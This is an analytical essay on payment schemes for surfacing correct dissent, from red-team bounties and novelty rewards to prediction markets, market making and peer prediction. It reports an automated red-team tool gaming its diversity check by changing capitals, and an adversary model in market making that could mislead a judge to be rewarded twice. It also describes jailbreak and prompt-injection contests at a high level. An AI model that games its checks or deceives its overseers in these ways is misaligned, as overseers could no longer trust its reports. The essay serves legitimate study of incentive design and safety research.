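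The human preferences are an uncertain standard too. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* worked out that researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. The benchmark also measures agreement with a researcher, and nobody ran the proposed experiments, so a model would lose a mark for correctly noticing a fatal flaw that the researcher had missed.

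## Paying red-teamers to find faults

*Red-teaming* means trying to make a system misbehave so that its developer can fix the faults before someone exploits them. A red-teamer can often settle a dispute by making the system fail, whereas researchers disagree about research plans partly because nobody runs the experiment. People red-team for wages, prizes and bounties, and developers also train models to do it. In a contest run by the AI security company Gray Swan, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents built on 13 leading models. According to NIST, the US standards agency, at least one attempt succeeded against every model.

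A demonstration counts no matter how many reviewers thought the system was safe, but the finder has to produce it. To collect a bounty for the image-file overflow, the fifth reviewer would probably have to build the crafted file herself. Suppose this takes effort she values at 60, on top of the 10 for writing the report. If she is 90% confident that the overflow is real, and the reward is 100 with no penalty, she expects to gain 90 − 70 = 20. Below 70% confidence she would expect a loss, so she wouldn't start, and the team would never hear of her suspicion.

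### What each payment design rewards

Suppose a tester has one day and two places to look. One probably contains a familiar, minor fault that ten testers, including her, are looking for. Each has an 80% chance of finding it. The other may contain a critical fault of a new kind. Nobody else is looking there, and she has a 10% chance of finding it. Her average earnings depend on how the developer pays.

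| Payment | Familiar minor fault | New critical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Flat wage of $300 a day | $300 | $300 |
| $500 for each confirmed finding | $400 | $50 |
| $200 for a minor fault, $5,000 for a critical one | $160 | $500 |
| $500 to the first finder only | $50 | $50 |
| $500 for each finding, plus $4,000 for a new kind of fault | $400 | $450 |

A red-teamer on a flat wage gets paid without anyone having to confirm her findings. She earns the same even if a finding duplicates someone else's or the developer dismisses it. She can therefore report an unpopular fault without risking her pay, but she can also spend the day glancing at the easy places.

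Paying for each confirmed finding gives red-teamers a reason to work, but mostly on faults that many people can find. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, a 2025 contest with $171,800 in prizes, combined several ways of paying. A $15,000 pool for the first two weeks was split equally among all successful attacks, or "breaks", so with 3,000 breaks, each would earn $5. Participants could not earn more by breaking the same model in the same way twice, but different people could each be paid for the same break, so one that 500 people found paid each of them as much as one that only one person found. Another $86,000 went to the people with the most breaks. Gray Swan paid 161 of the thousands who took part.

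Payment by severity makes the rare critical fault attractive, and large companies mostly use this design for security flaws. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI pays up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one, before bonuses. Google's AI bounty also varies by product. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, it pays up to $20,000 for altering a victim's account or data through a flagship product such as Gemini, and up to $15,000 through a less important one. The company confirms the flaw and decides how severe it is. If it accepts the tester's critical fault but classes it as minor, her average return for the day falls from $500 to $20. Security bounties also commonly pay only the first person to report a flaw, which in this example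 would cut the return on the familiar fault from $160 to about $20.

A first-finder prize discourages people from crowding around an easy fault, but it also makes any search risky. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all five biological safety questions. If ten equally able teams competed and one was certain to succeed, each could expect only $2,500. A team that got four answers would receive whatever OpenAI chose to give it. OpenAI's earlier *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) had ten questions and also offered $10,000 to the first team that got the model to answer them all using several prompts.

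The contest with Gray Swan had a similar bonus of $300 for the first person to break a model on every target behaviour released in a given week. Someone who was the only person to solve the hardest target did not qualify if they missed an easy one.

Bonuses for new kinds of fault come closest to paying for a minority view, because a report that repeats what others have said can't earn one. Google adds bonuses for novelty and report quality that can raise a $20,000 payment to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025) describes a $500,000 contest that OpenAI ran in 2025 for previously unidentified flaws in its open-weight models. The judges, several of whom came from OpenAI according to Infosecurity Magazine, scored severity, breadth of harm, novelty and reproducibility.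 Under this design, the finder and the developer can disagree about whether a fault is new as well as whether it matters.

### When the developer says it doesn't matter

A developer can agree that its system behaved as a red-teamer described and still pay nothing. When OpenAI opened its first bounty in 2023, it excluded model safety problems because "they are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. Google's AI bounty also excludes jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules) and alignment issues, which Google encourages people to report through its products instead. Someone who discovers that a model misleads its users may therefore earn nothing, even if the discovery is more important than a leaked password.

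In March, OpenAI began paying for reports of some safety problems (*Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*, OpenAI, 2026). An attack that hijacks a user's agent through hidden text qualifies only if it works at least half the time. Reports of other harmful actions by an agent must show "plausible and material harm". OpenAI may also pay for flaws outside its listed categories if they have a direct path to harm and a specific fix. According to Quinn, the top safety payment at launch was $7,500, while a security flaw could earn $100,000.

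A reproducibility threshold makes reports easier to confirm but excludes some real faults. An attack that works one time in five fails OpenAI's test, yet someone who makes five independent attempts has about a two-thirds chance of succeeding at least once. The requirement for a specific fix also excludes faults that nobody yet knows how to repair.

OpenAI's own teams assess these reports, so the company that would have to pay for a finding and fix the fault also decides whether it counts. In the 2025 agent contest, a panel of AI judges gave the first verdict, and participants could appeal to experts from the British and American government AI institutes. A successful appeal kept the original submission time, so a participant whose entry was wrongly rejected could still win a first-place bonus. Gray Swan's *Dangerous Reasoning Challenge*, held two months later, also had people review breaks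 that the AI judges had approved.

In the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, run by the mobile industry's trade association, GSMA, two of three judges had to approve a finding, and their decision was final. If each judge independently approves 40% of valid findings and 10% of invalid ones, the panel approves 35% of valid findings and 3% of invalid ones. Compared with a single judge, the panel approves far fewer invalid findings and only slightly fewer valid ones. But if a valid finding contradicts something all three judges believe, and each would approve it only 10% of the time, the panel approves it 3% of the time.

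Some red-teaming programs pay only for complete success. For Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get past a prototype safety filter. Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model gave detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody managed it. This was good evidence that the filter was hard to defeat completely. But when the prize depends on complete success, a participant who finds one narrow gap has a reason to keep working on it privately, or to give up without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* again offered its rewards, of up to $25,000, for universal jailbreaks.

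### Reports that cost almost nothing to write

Most bounties don't fine people for incorrect reports, so the penalty in the earlier inequality is zero. If an AI system can write a report for $5 and a confirmed report earns $500, submitting any report with more than a 1% chance of being right is profitable on average.

Companies have responded by restricting who can submit reports, or what they can submit. *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty after a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme that July in response to the flood. Limiting entry to people with a good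 record would remove many false reports, but it would also shut out newcomers whose reports are correct.

OpenAI instead pays a multiple of the basic bounty for high-quality reports, and particularly values a reliable demonstration of the flaw. It also pays larger loyalty bonuses to people in the higher tiers of its programme, so two people can earn different amounts for the same discovery.

A developer could also ask for a deposit. Suppose a finder must put down $50 to report a fault that pays $500, and loses the deposit if the developer rejects her report. The confidence she needs for reporting to be worthwhile rises from 1% to 10%, which would deter most careless reports. But if the developer, like the lead engineer, upholds only one in ten valid reports of an unfamiliar kind, the deposit cuts the average gain of a finder who is certain she is right from $45 to nothing. Deposits therefore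 work much better for flaws that a test can confirm than for flaws whose importance is open to dispute.

### Rewarding a red-team model for novelty

Developers increasingly train models to search for faults. OpenAI, for example, used self-play to train *GPT-Red* (2026), a red-teaming model. The simplest approach is to reward every successful attack equally, but this has the same problem as paying people for each confirmed finding.

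Suppose one attack works 90% of the time and another, which exposes a different fault, works 50% of the time. A model that receives a reward of 1 for each success gets 0.4 less on average when it tries the second attack, so training pushes it towards using only the first. After 1,000 attempts, the developer has seen about 900 successful attacks, all exposing the same fault.

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) adds a reward for novelty. The red-team model, *π*, receives an instruction *z* and writes a test prompt *x*, to which the target model gives a reply *y*. Training maximises the average value of

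*R*(*y*) − *β D*_KL(*π* ‖ *π*_ref) − *λ*_E log *π*(*x*|*z*) + Σᵢ *λ*ᵢ*B*ᵢ(*x*).

The first term, *R*(*y*), is the reward for getting a bad reply. The second penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model, usually the red-team model before this training. The third, an entropy bonus, is larger when the model writes something it was unlikely to write, so it discourages the model from settling on one prompt. Each *B*ᵢ(*x*) measures how much the prompt differs from earlier ones, for example in wording or meaning, and each *λ*ᵢ sets the weight given to that difference.

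In the example with two attacks, suppose the novelty score is the share of attempts that used some other approach, and the formula omits the second and third terms. With a weight of 0.8, the two attacks earn equal rewards when the model uses the first for three-quarters of its attempts and the second for the rest. With a weight below 0.4, the bonus can never make up for the second attack's lower success rate. A very large weight can lead the model to use attacks that don't work, because the formula rewards novelty even when an attack fails. At 2, the model would also spend a tenth of its attempts on a third approach that never works.

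*CDE* (2025), a more general method for training language models, caps the novelty bonus at a fraction of the main reward, so an attempt that earns nothing for success also earns nothing for novelty. In red-teaming, this would prevent a model from earning reward for attacks that are novel but fail.

A harder problem is deciding which attacks are really different. *PIPETTE* (2026) questions the common assumption that a red-teamer with a higher success rate finds more vulnerabilities, and that its attacks are therefore better for training a defence. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) describes *PIPETTE*'s comparison of two automated tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which attacked the same small model on 560 tasks. The researchers trained a separate version of the model on each tool's successful attacks, then tested both versions against three new attacks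 on 40 difficult tasks.

| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the tool succeeded | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Hijacked tasks after retraining, worst of three attacks | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

The tool with more successes produced the weaker defence. A gap of eight tasks could be due to chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried. They think the tools kept reusing a few tricks, although both tools included rewards or checks intended to produce variety. Those rewards and checks measured differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it satisfied its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

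PIPETTE groups successful attacks by technique and gives a bonus only when a successful attack uses a technique it hasn't found before. Agents trained with the system resisted standard attacks more than 99.5% of the time on average, but attackers that could revise their attempts about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. One trained agent completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62%, so its resistance to attacks didn't come from refusing to work. PIPETTE also teaches the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from the novelty bonus.

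How a scheme groups faults could matter as much to the fifth reviewer as the size of the bonus. If the scheme files her overflow under "memory errors", a category with hundreds of earlier reports, she gets no bonus even though nobody else noticed the missing check.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

A group that wants objections can also appoint someone to make them. A *devil's advocate* argues against the group's preferred option whether or not she believes the argument, so she resembles a red-teamer on a flat wage. Because she would object either way, only the content of her argument can count as evidence.

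Experiments with people suggest that this difference affects how a group thinks. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared a person who sincerely held a minority view with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group knew that one advocate agreed with the position she argued and that another disagreed with it, but didn't know what the third believed. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the three. In *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, published the same year, Nemeth, Connell and colleagues found that a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. Both studies measured the ideas that dissent provoked, not whether groups reached a correct decision.

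Role-played dissent can still be better than none. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan reported in 1986 that groups using a devil's advocate made recommendations on a business case that raters judged better than those of groups told to seek consensus, though the consensus groups were more satisfied. The experiment did not compare devil's advocates with people who really objected.

In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates, one of whom was the right choice. Each member had only part of the information, and the best candidate stood out only when the group combined it all. Groups whose members all began by favouring the same wrong candidate almost never found the right one. Groups that began with different preferences did significantly better, even when nobody favoured the right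 candidate, and better still when one member did.

In this case dissent improved the decision as well as the discussion. Groups that disagreed discussed the information more intensively, which helped them find facts that only one member knew. This benefit depends on members having different information. The five reviewers of the patch can all read the same code, so disagreement would help them mainly by making someone look at the callers again.

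Developers can give the role of devil's advocate to a language model, which has no career to protect. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested such advocates in groups that received recommendations from another AI system. Some advocates could hold a conversation and others could not, and each challenged either the recommendation or the group's majority. The study found some evidence that groups relied on the recommendations more appropriately when the advocate challenged those recommendations.

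Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) studied the lone dissenter's experience in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*. They put 48 people into 12 groups, each with three senior members and one junior member. When a language model supplied counterarguments, participants, especially the junior members, found the atmosphere more flexible and were more satisfied with the discussion and its outcome. That may make it easier for someone in the fifth reviewer's position to speak, but satisfaction doesn't measure whether the groups made better decisions.

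## Markets that pay for moving a prediction

In a prediction market, a dissenter objects by changing a shared probability. For the image-file patch, this could be the probability that the patch contains a serious flaw, which any reviewer may change. Once a check settles the question, the team pays each reviewer according to how much her change improved the prediction.

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, analyses a widely used payment rule of this kind. Someone who moves the probability of a flaw from *p* to *p*′ receives

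ln(*p*′/*p*) if the flaw is real, and ln((1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*)) if it isn't,

multiplied by a fixed sum, say $100. If the result is negative, she pays the team.

Suppose four approvals have brought the predicted probability of a flaw down to 0.1, and a reviewer who is 60% confident there is one moves it to 0.6. If she is right, she gains ln 6 = 1.79, or $179. If she is wrong, she loses 0.81, or $81. By her own estimate, she gains 0.6 × 1.79 − 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.75 on average. Any other number would earn her less on average. For example, moving the prediction to 0.3 would earn 0.56, and moving it to 0.9 would earn 0.44. She would earn nothing by leaving it at 0.1, so she gives up no reward by objecting.

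### Why the first dissenter earns most

Suppose the market opened at 0.5 and two more reviewers follow the dissenter.

| Reviewer | Change in probability | Payment if the flaw is real | Payment if the patch is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| First approver | 0.5 to 0.2 | −$92 | $47 |
| Next three approvers together | 0.2 to 0.1 | −$69 | $12 |
| Dissenter | 0.1 to 0.6 | $179 | −$81 |
| First follower | 0.6 to 0.8 | $29 | −$69 |
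| Second follower | 0.8 to 0.85 | $6 | −$29 |
| Team's total cost | 0.5 to 0.85 | $53 | −$120 |

The followers earn little because the dissenter has already moved the probability most of the way. Each person is paid for the change from the previous person's probability to their own, so the team's total cost depends only on the opening and closing probabilities. In a market that opens at 0.5, the total can't exceed ln 2, or $69, however many people take part.

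Correct dissent pays more in these markets when approvers make correlated errors. An approver who relied on the same comment as the first has no new information and should leave the probability unchanged. If the approvers instead treat their opinions as independent and push the probability down to 0.02, a dissenter who moves it to 0.6 gains $340 if she is right, while her loss if she is wrong rises only from $81 to $90.

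The rule gives her a reason to trade quickly, before someone else finds the flaw. If she may trade more than once, it can also give her a reason to mislead the other traders. Suppose she knows about the overflow but first moves the number from 0.1 to 0.05, which costs her $69. If the others take this as evidence and lower it further to 0.02, she can then move it to 0.6 and finish $92 better off than if she had moved it straight from 0.1 to 0.6.

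All these payments depend on checking predictions against outcomes. The team could check a few questions at random and scale up the payments. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of asking people whether ten studies will replicate when only one may be repeated. But a team usually tests the option that looks best, not a random one, and the market may have determined which option looks best.

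### When a warning prevents its own test

In 1999, Hanson proposed *decision markets*, which predict how each available option would turn out. The decision maker chooses the most promising option, and the bets on the others are void.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show how paying experts for moving a prediction can discourage a correct warning. In their example, a company is choosing between solar and wind power, and the market's current predictions are a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she says so, the company invests in wind, nobody learns how solar would have done, and she earns nothing. If she instead reports her true view of solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, which she believes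 is the worse investment. She then expects to earn 2/9 under their scoring rule for correcting the prediction about solar.

An expert who thinks a neglected option is underrated has the same problem. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager hiring one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert who believes A's chance is 70% can profit from that knowledge only if the manager hires A, so she has a reason to push down the market's estimate for B.

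Chen and colleagues show that the decision maker can restore honesty by giving every option some chance of being tried and dividing each payment by that option's chance, as with rare checks. The energy expert would then earn 2/9 on average for correcting the solar prediction, whether the company picked solar one time in ten or half the time, so she would no longer gain by influencing the choice.

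They also prove that the risk is unavoidable. Two experts who disagree only about an option that nobody will ever try must expect the same payment from any given report, so no payment rule can make honesty the single best choice for both.

This remedy is expensive when an option is dangerous. Suppose the market puts the chance of a serious flaw at 90%, and merging a flawed patch would cost $1 million. If the team merges the patch anyway 1% of the time to keep predictions honest, it loses $9,000 on average, and a payment of $69 must grow to $6,900. Merging it 0.1% of the time cuts the average loss to $900 but raises the payment to $69,000. If the team can pay at most $1,000, it would have to merge the patch at least 6.9% of the time.

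The traders must also believe that the team would go through with it. Chen and colleagues concede that a manager who deliberately risks hiring the slower developer is "simply not credible". For software, the team can avoid most of the danger by running the rejected patch on an isolated machine and having the market predict the result. This test works less well if the feared harm appears only when many people use the software.

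The 2014 paper offers an alternative in which the company asks one expert for a recommendation and pays her a share of the profit. The company can then follow her advice every time, because she earns most when it chooses well. But the paper leaves open how to pay several experts who disagree. A team that picked its adviser at random from its five reviewers would have only a one-in-five chance of picking the one who found the overflow.

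### Letting a later forecast stand in for the truth

Some questions never get a check at all. For these, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose using the last participant's forecast as a substitute for the truth. Participants report one at a time, and each sees all the earlier forecasts. After every report the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. If the last forecast is *r*, someone who moved the probability from *p* to *p*′ receives

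*r* ln(*p*′/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*)).

The last participant's forecast might be a reasonable substitute because that participant has seen the most information. However, someone who reports just before the end could sway that forecast and might gain by exaggerating, because the rule pays more when both forecasts are confident. The last *k* participants therefore get a flat fee. Everyone else has at least *k* people after them, whose own evidence dilutes any attempt to mislead. By the paper's formula, *k* = 6 is enough if each participant independently receives a clue that is right 80% of the time.

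Srinivasan and colleagues prove that this produces a *truthful equilibrium*, in which honesty is each participant's best choice if the others are honest. If everyone repeats the opening number, nobody earns anything because nobody has improved it. The proof requires several conditions, all of which would be hard to meet in the patch review.

| Condition | In the patch review |
|---|---|
| Everyone has a *common prior*, meaning that they start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have observed | Some reviewers trust comments in code more than others do |
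| Everyone reasons perfectly, cares only about average pay, and knows this about the others | Later reviewers may take the objection for a blunder |
| Different evidence leads to different forecasts, so others can work out what someone saw | A forecast of 0.6 could come from tracing the callers or from a hunch |
| Each person's evidence is independent of the others' once the truth is fixed | Everyone has read the same comment |
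| Everyone has some useful evidence, and nobody has conclusive proof | Some reviewers only glance at the code, while a crash report might be conclusive |

If the conditions held, later reviewers would see the forecast jump from 0.1 to 0.6, infer that the dissenter had found something important, and combine it with their own evidence. If the last forecast were 0.9, she would earn $153. But if later reviewers don't understand her objection and return the forecast to 0.1, she loses $55, even though she was right. She breaks even if the last forecast is about 0.31.

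The fifth reviewer can anticipate this. Suppose she is 90% sure of the overflow, but thinks there is only a 30% chance that later reviewers will follow her reasoning and finish at 0.9, and expects them to finish at 0.1 otherwise. The average final forecast is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. If her own report doesn't alter those chances, reporting 0.34 pays her best despite her near certainty. On average, it earns her $21, while an honest report of 0.9 would lose her $70.

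An approver can even profit from the shared mistake. If the first approver moves the prediction from 0.5 to 0.1 because of the comment and everyone after her leaves it there, she earns $37 for the error.

One of the paper's variations, which lets an organiser put *k* people it trusts last, would help. The team could reserve those places for engineers who have agreed to trace the callers, though the fifth reviewer's pay would then depend on how well those engineers traced them.

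Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test their market on people. The closest evidence Lehmann reviews is a 2021 experiment in which 1,284 people recruited online answered forecasting questions. Those who earned more for matching the predictions of "superforecasters", people with a strong forecasting record, were significantly more accurate than those with no reward for accuracy. This suggests that rewards can be based on a trusted forecast instead of the truth when people expect that forecast to be right, but the fifth reviewer expects the last forecast to be wrong.

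### Predicting what the judge will come to believe

A market can also reward an argument directly. In Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020), one model, the predictor, forecasts what a human judge will believe after hearing all the relevant arguments. A second model, the adversary, writes an argument meant to move the judge's view as far as possible from that forecast. The predictor then updates its forecast, and the two models repeat the process until the forecast stops changing. After training, the developers keep the predictor and discard the adversary.

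Suppose the predictor forecasts that the lead engineer will eventually give the patch a 10% chance of being flawed. The adversary points out that function 7 doesn't check the length, and the forecast rises to 90%. The adversary's reward is the size of the change, 0.8, regardless of how many reviewers approved the patch. If the process works, a stable forecast already accounts for every argument that could change the engineer's mind.

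The adversary is rewarded for moving the forecast in either direction, so one that planned ahead could mislead the engineer, then correct itself, and be rewarded both times. Moving the forecast from 0.1 to 0.9, back to 0.1 and up to 0.9 again would earn 2.4 instead of 0.8. Hubinger therefore wants the adversary to optimize only for its current step. He expects this to be easier to verify than a rule that lets a model plan within one conversation but not beyond it, since an overseer only has to detect whether the model plans several steps ahead at all.

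A commenter on the post pointed out that the judge has an easier task in debate, where he only has to say which of two arguments is better. In market making, he has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments he has read. Market making suits an objector who can point to function 7, because reading that one function is enough to check the objection. Rebutting a vague claim that one of 1,024 functions is faulty could require the engineer to read them all, whereas a debate would quickly narrow the claim to one function.

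A more basic objection is that the judge's eventual view may be wrong. If the lead engineer would still trust the comment after hearing every argument, 10% is the correct forecast, and the adversary gets no lasting reward for telling him about function 7. Hubinger acknowledges that people may find false arguments more convincing than true ones, and hopes that letting the adversary question saved earlier versions of itself will expose lies. Such questioning would do little to help a judge who misreads an honest argument. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, mainstream judges who started out wrong usually stayed wrong, and a predictor trained on their judgments would score well by forecasting their mistakes.

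In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tried a simplified version on 16 language models. Each model gave a probability for an answer, wrote an argument meant to shift that probability as far as possible, and then gave a new probability, for up to ten rounds. The Qwen models' accuracy rose by six to ten points on average across five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. The GPT and Llama models mostly gained much less, and both of OpenAI's open-weight models got worse on four of the five sets.

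These results provide little evidence about whether the incentives work, because the researchers only prompted the models and didn't train them for reward. They compared each final answer with the model's first one, so some of the gain may come from having time to reconsider. They also report only net changes, so readers can't tell how often an argument led a model to abandon a right answer.

### Paying for a correction

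Paying people as soon as they change a prediction can also discourage them from telling the whole truth. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, imagine a buyer who thinks an event has a 10% chance and a seller who knows two relevant facts. The first fact alone would raise the buyer's estimate to 40%, but both together would raise it only to 20%. If the buyer pays for how much each message seems to improve her forecast under the logarithmic rule, the first fact alone looks worth 0.31 and the two together 0.04, so the seller earns more by withholding the second fact.

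Their alternative, which extends market making to other kinds of decision, delays payment until nobody wants to add anything. The judge then values each contribution using everything he has learned. If one model supplies the first fact and another supplies the second, the first model now loses 0.05 and the second model earns 0.09. A correct objection to a persuasive half-truth therefore earns a reward, provided the judge understands it.

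Even then, an objector may stay silent if her claim is easy to dismiss and expensive to defend. In another of Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's examples, a true claim would improve a decision by 1. Someone can cancel its effect with a cheap but misleading reply, and rebutting that reply takes evidence that costs 100 to produce. Nobody makes the true claim, because defending it would cost far more than it could earn.

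The fifth reviewer could face the same calculation. Anyone can take a few seconds to reply that the caller already checks the length, but she may have to build the crafted file to answer them. A tool that made test files easy to generate might therefore help her more than a larger reward.

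## Peer prediction and the minority report

In *peer prediction*, reviewers write their reports separately, and the team pays for each report according to how it relates to the others. Unlike in a self-resolving market, later reviewers can't dismiss the fifth reviewer's objection before the team pays her. But she can't persuade them either, so her payment depends on what they find for themselves.

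The simplest version of peer prediction pays reviewers for agreement. Suppose a reviewer finds an overflow and expects 30% of her colleagues to report a flaw. If the team pays her 1 for matching a randomly chosen colleague, she expects to earn 0.3 by objecting and 0.7 by approving.

### Paying more for rare answers

The *peer truth serum* pays more for matching on an answer that reviewers seldom give. A match on *x* pays 1/*R*(*x*), where *R*(*x*) is the usual share of reports that give the answer *x*. Suppose 10% of all reviews report a flaw and 90% approve. The fifth reviewer now earns 0.3/0.1 = 3 on average by objecting and 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 by approving. Objecting pays more because she expects three times as many objections as usual, even though she still expects most colleagues to approve.

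The reversal depends on her beliefs. Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016), in *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum*, call the requirement the *self-predicting condition*. Someone who finds the answer *x* must believe that

Pr(a peer reports *x*, given her finding) / *R*(*x*) > Pr(a peer reports *y*, given her finding) / *R*(*y*)

for every other answer *y*. In other words, finding an answer must raise her estimate of how many peers will give it by a larger factor than for any other answer. With only two verdicts, she must expect more than the usual 10% of colleagues to report a flaw in this patch.

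That is often true of an ordinary bug, but the comment "length already checked by caller" makes this one unusually easy to miss. If she realises this, she may expect only 5% of colleagues to object, and the serum then rewards her more for approving.

| Colleagues she expects to report a flaw | Agreement: object | Agreement: approve | Serum: object | Serum: approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 3.00 | 0.78 |
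| 5% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.06 |

These are averages before anyone else has reported. If the other four all approve, she matches nobody and earns nothing, while each approver matches three of four colleagues and earns 0.75/0.9 = 0.83. If one colleague also finds a flaw, the two objectors each match one colleague in four and earn 0.25/0.1 = 2.5, while the three approvers earn 0.56 each. The serum can therefore reward two correct objectors very well, but it pays a lone objector nothing even if she is correct.

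The reward also depends on how the team groups objections. If every objection counts as "flaw", a reviewer who reports an overflow in function 7 will match a colleague who complains about a variable's name. If the category is as narrow as "overflow in function 7", the premium for a match will be much larger, but a match will be much less likely.

### Scoring the belief behind a report

The peer truth serum descends from the scheme in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005), in which each person reports what she observed. The scheme calculates what someone with that observation should believe about another person's report, then scores this implied belief with a proper scoring rule instead of comparing the two reports directly.

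In Miller and colleagues' example, a product is equally likely to be good or poor. A good product pleases 85% of customers and a poor one pleases 45%. A customer who dislikes the product should still expect 54% of others to like it, so paying her to agree with them would lead her to hide her bad experience. Under their scheme, reporting "disliked" counts as predicting a 54% chance that the next customer liked it, while reporting "liked" counts as predicting 71%. Her true belief is 54%, so under the logarithmic rule she averages a higher score if she is honest (−0.69) than if she lies (−0.75). Adding a constant can make her payments positive.

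The difference is small, and so is the reward for effort. By the same figures, a customer who tries the product and reports honestly scores only 0.024 more on average than one who writes "liked" without trying it. If she needs an extra 10 on average to make trying the product worth the effort, the scheme has to multiply the scores by about 415. Her payment could then vary by as much as 375, depending on what she and the other customer report.

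The scheme requires figures for how common good products are and how often customers like each kind, and the customers must agree with those figures. This is the common prior assumption. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the figures from past ratings. Where people may disagree with the estimates, the researchers suggest asking for their beliefs before showing them the product, since the experience might change those beliefs.

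The fifth reviewer's problem is harder to fix. She knows that the patch has a flaw and that the comment will mislead her colleagues. Miller and colleagues discuss the same problem in Prendergast's model of yes-men. They conclude that no scoring rule can isolate a worker's own evidence, because she will mix it with what she knows about the boss's opinion.

Their remedy is to ask about the two things separately. An economist on a mixed panel could rate a proposal once from an economist's point of view and once from a computer scientist's. The fifth reviewer could say whether the code has a flaw and whether a reader who trusts the comment would notice it. Her colleagues' reports would be a good test of the second answer, but not of the first if nobody else has traced the callers. The Bayesian truth serum is a related method in which everyone predicts the others' answers.

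### When everyone gives the same answer

Honest reporting is an equilibrium in the scheme of Miller and colleagues, but there are others. In their example, customers who all write "liked" whatever happened would score −0.34 each, while honest customers average −0.63. If one customer truthfully reported a bad experience while the rest wrote "liked", she would score −0.62, so she would do better to write "liked" too.

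In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested whether people find such equilibria. Players recruited online imagined visiting a house on Halloween and privately received either M&M's or gummy bears. One kind of house gave M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and players knew these odds. Each player told a clown which sweet they had received, and was paid according to how their claim compared with the others'. Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds and could see a summary of earlier claims, but they couldn't talk to each other.

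| Payment rule | What happened |
|---|---|
| All claiming M&M's pays $1.50 each, all claiming gummy bears $1.20, honesty about $0.91 | About 46% of groups ended up always claiming M&M's, and under 5% ended up honest |
| Any match pays $1.50 | 36% of groups ended up always claiming gummy bears, and under 4% ended up honest |
| Four players, with full agreement no longer an equilibrium | Under 5% of groups settled on a fixed split of claims, and none ended up honest |
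| Four players, with full agreement paying $0.15 and honesty about $0.50 | Under 2% of groups settled on one claim, and none ended up honest |
| A flat $0.90 each round, playing alone | Two-thirds of players were honest throughout |

The amounts are payments per round, and each player received the average as a bonus. Under the second rule, either sweet would have worked equally well as the group's standard answer. Groups settled on gummy bears, the slightly more common sweet (55%), and some players later said they chose them for this reason. A review team might settle on "no flaw" in the same way, since that is what reviewers usually find.

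The last two peer-prediction rules discouraged players from coordinating but did not make them honest. Under the third rule, more than half the players behaved almost at random, perhaps because the payments were too complicated to follow.

Lehmann notes that the game made coordination easy and honesty effortless. Flat pay would probably do worse if players had to work to learn the answer. The people on flat pay also played alone and saw nobody else's claims, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the payment rule. But repetition is realistic for a review team, and more so for models in training, which may receive rewards for the same kind of report many thousands of times.

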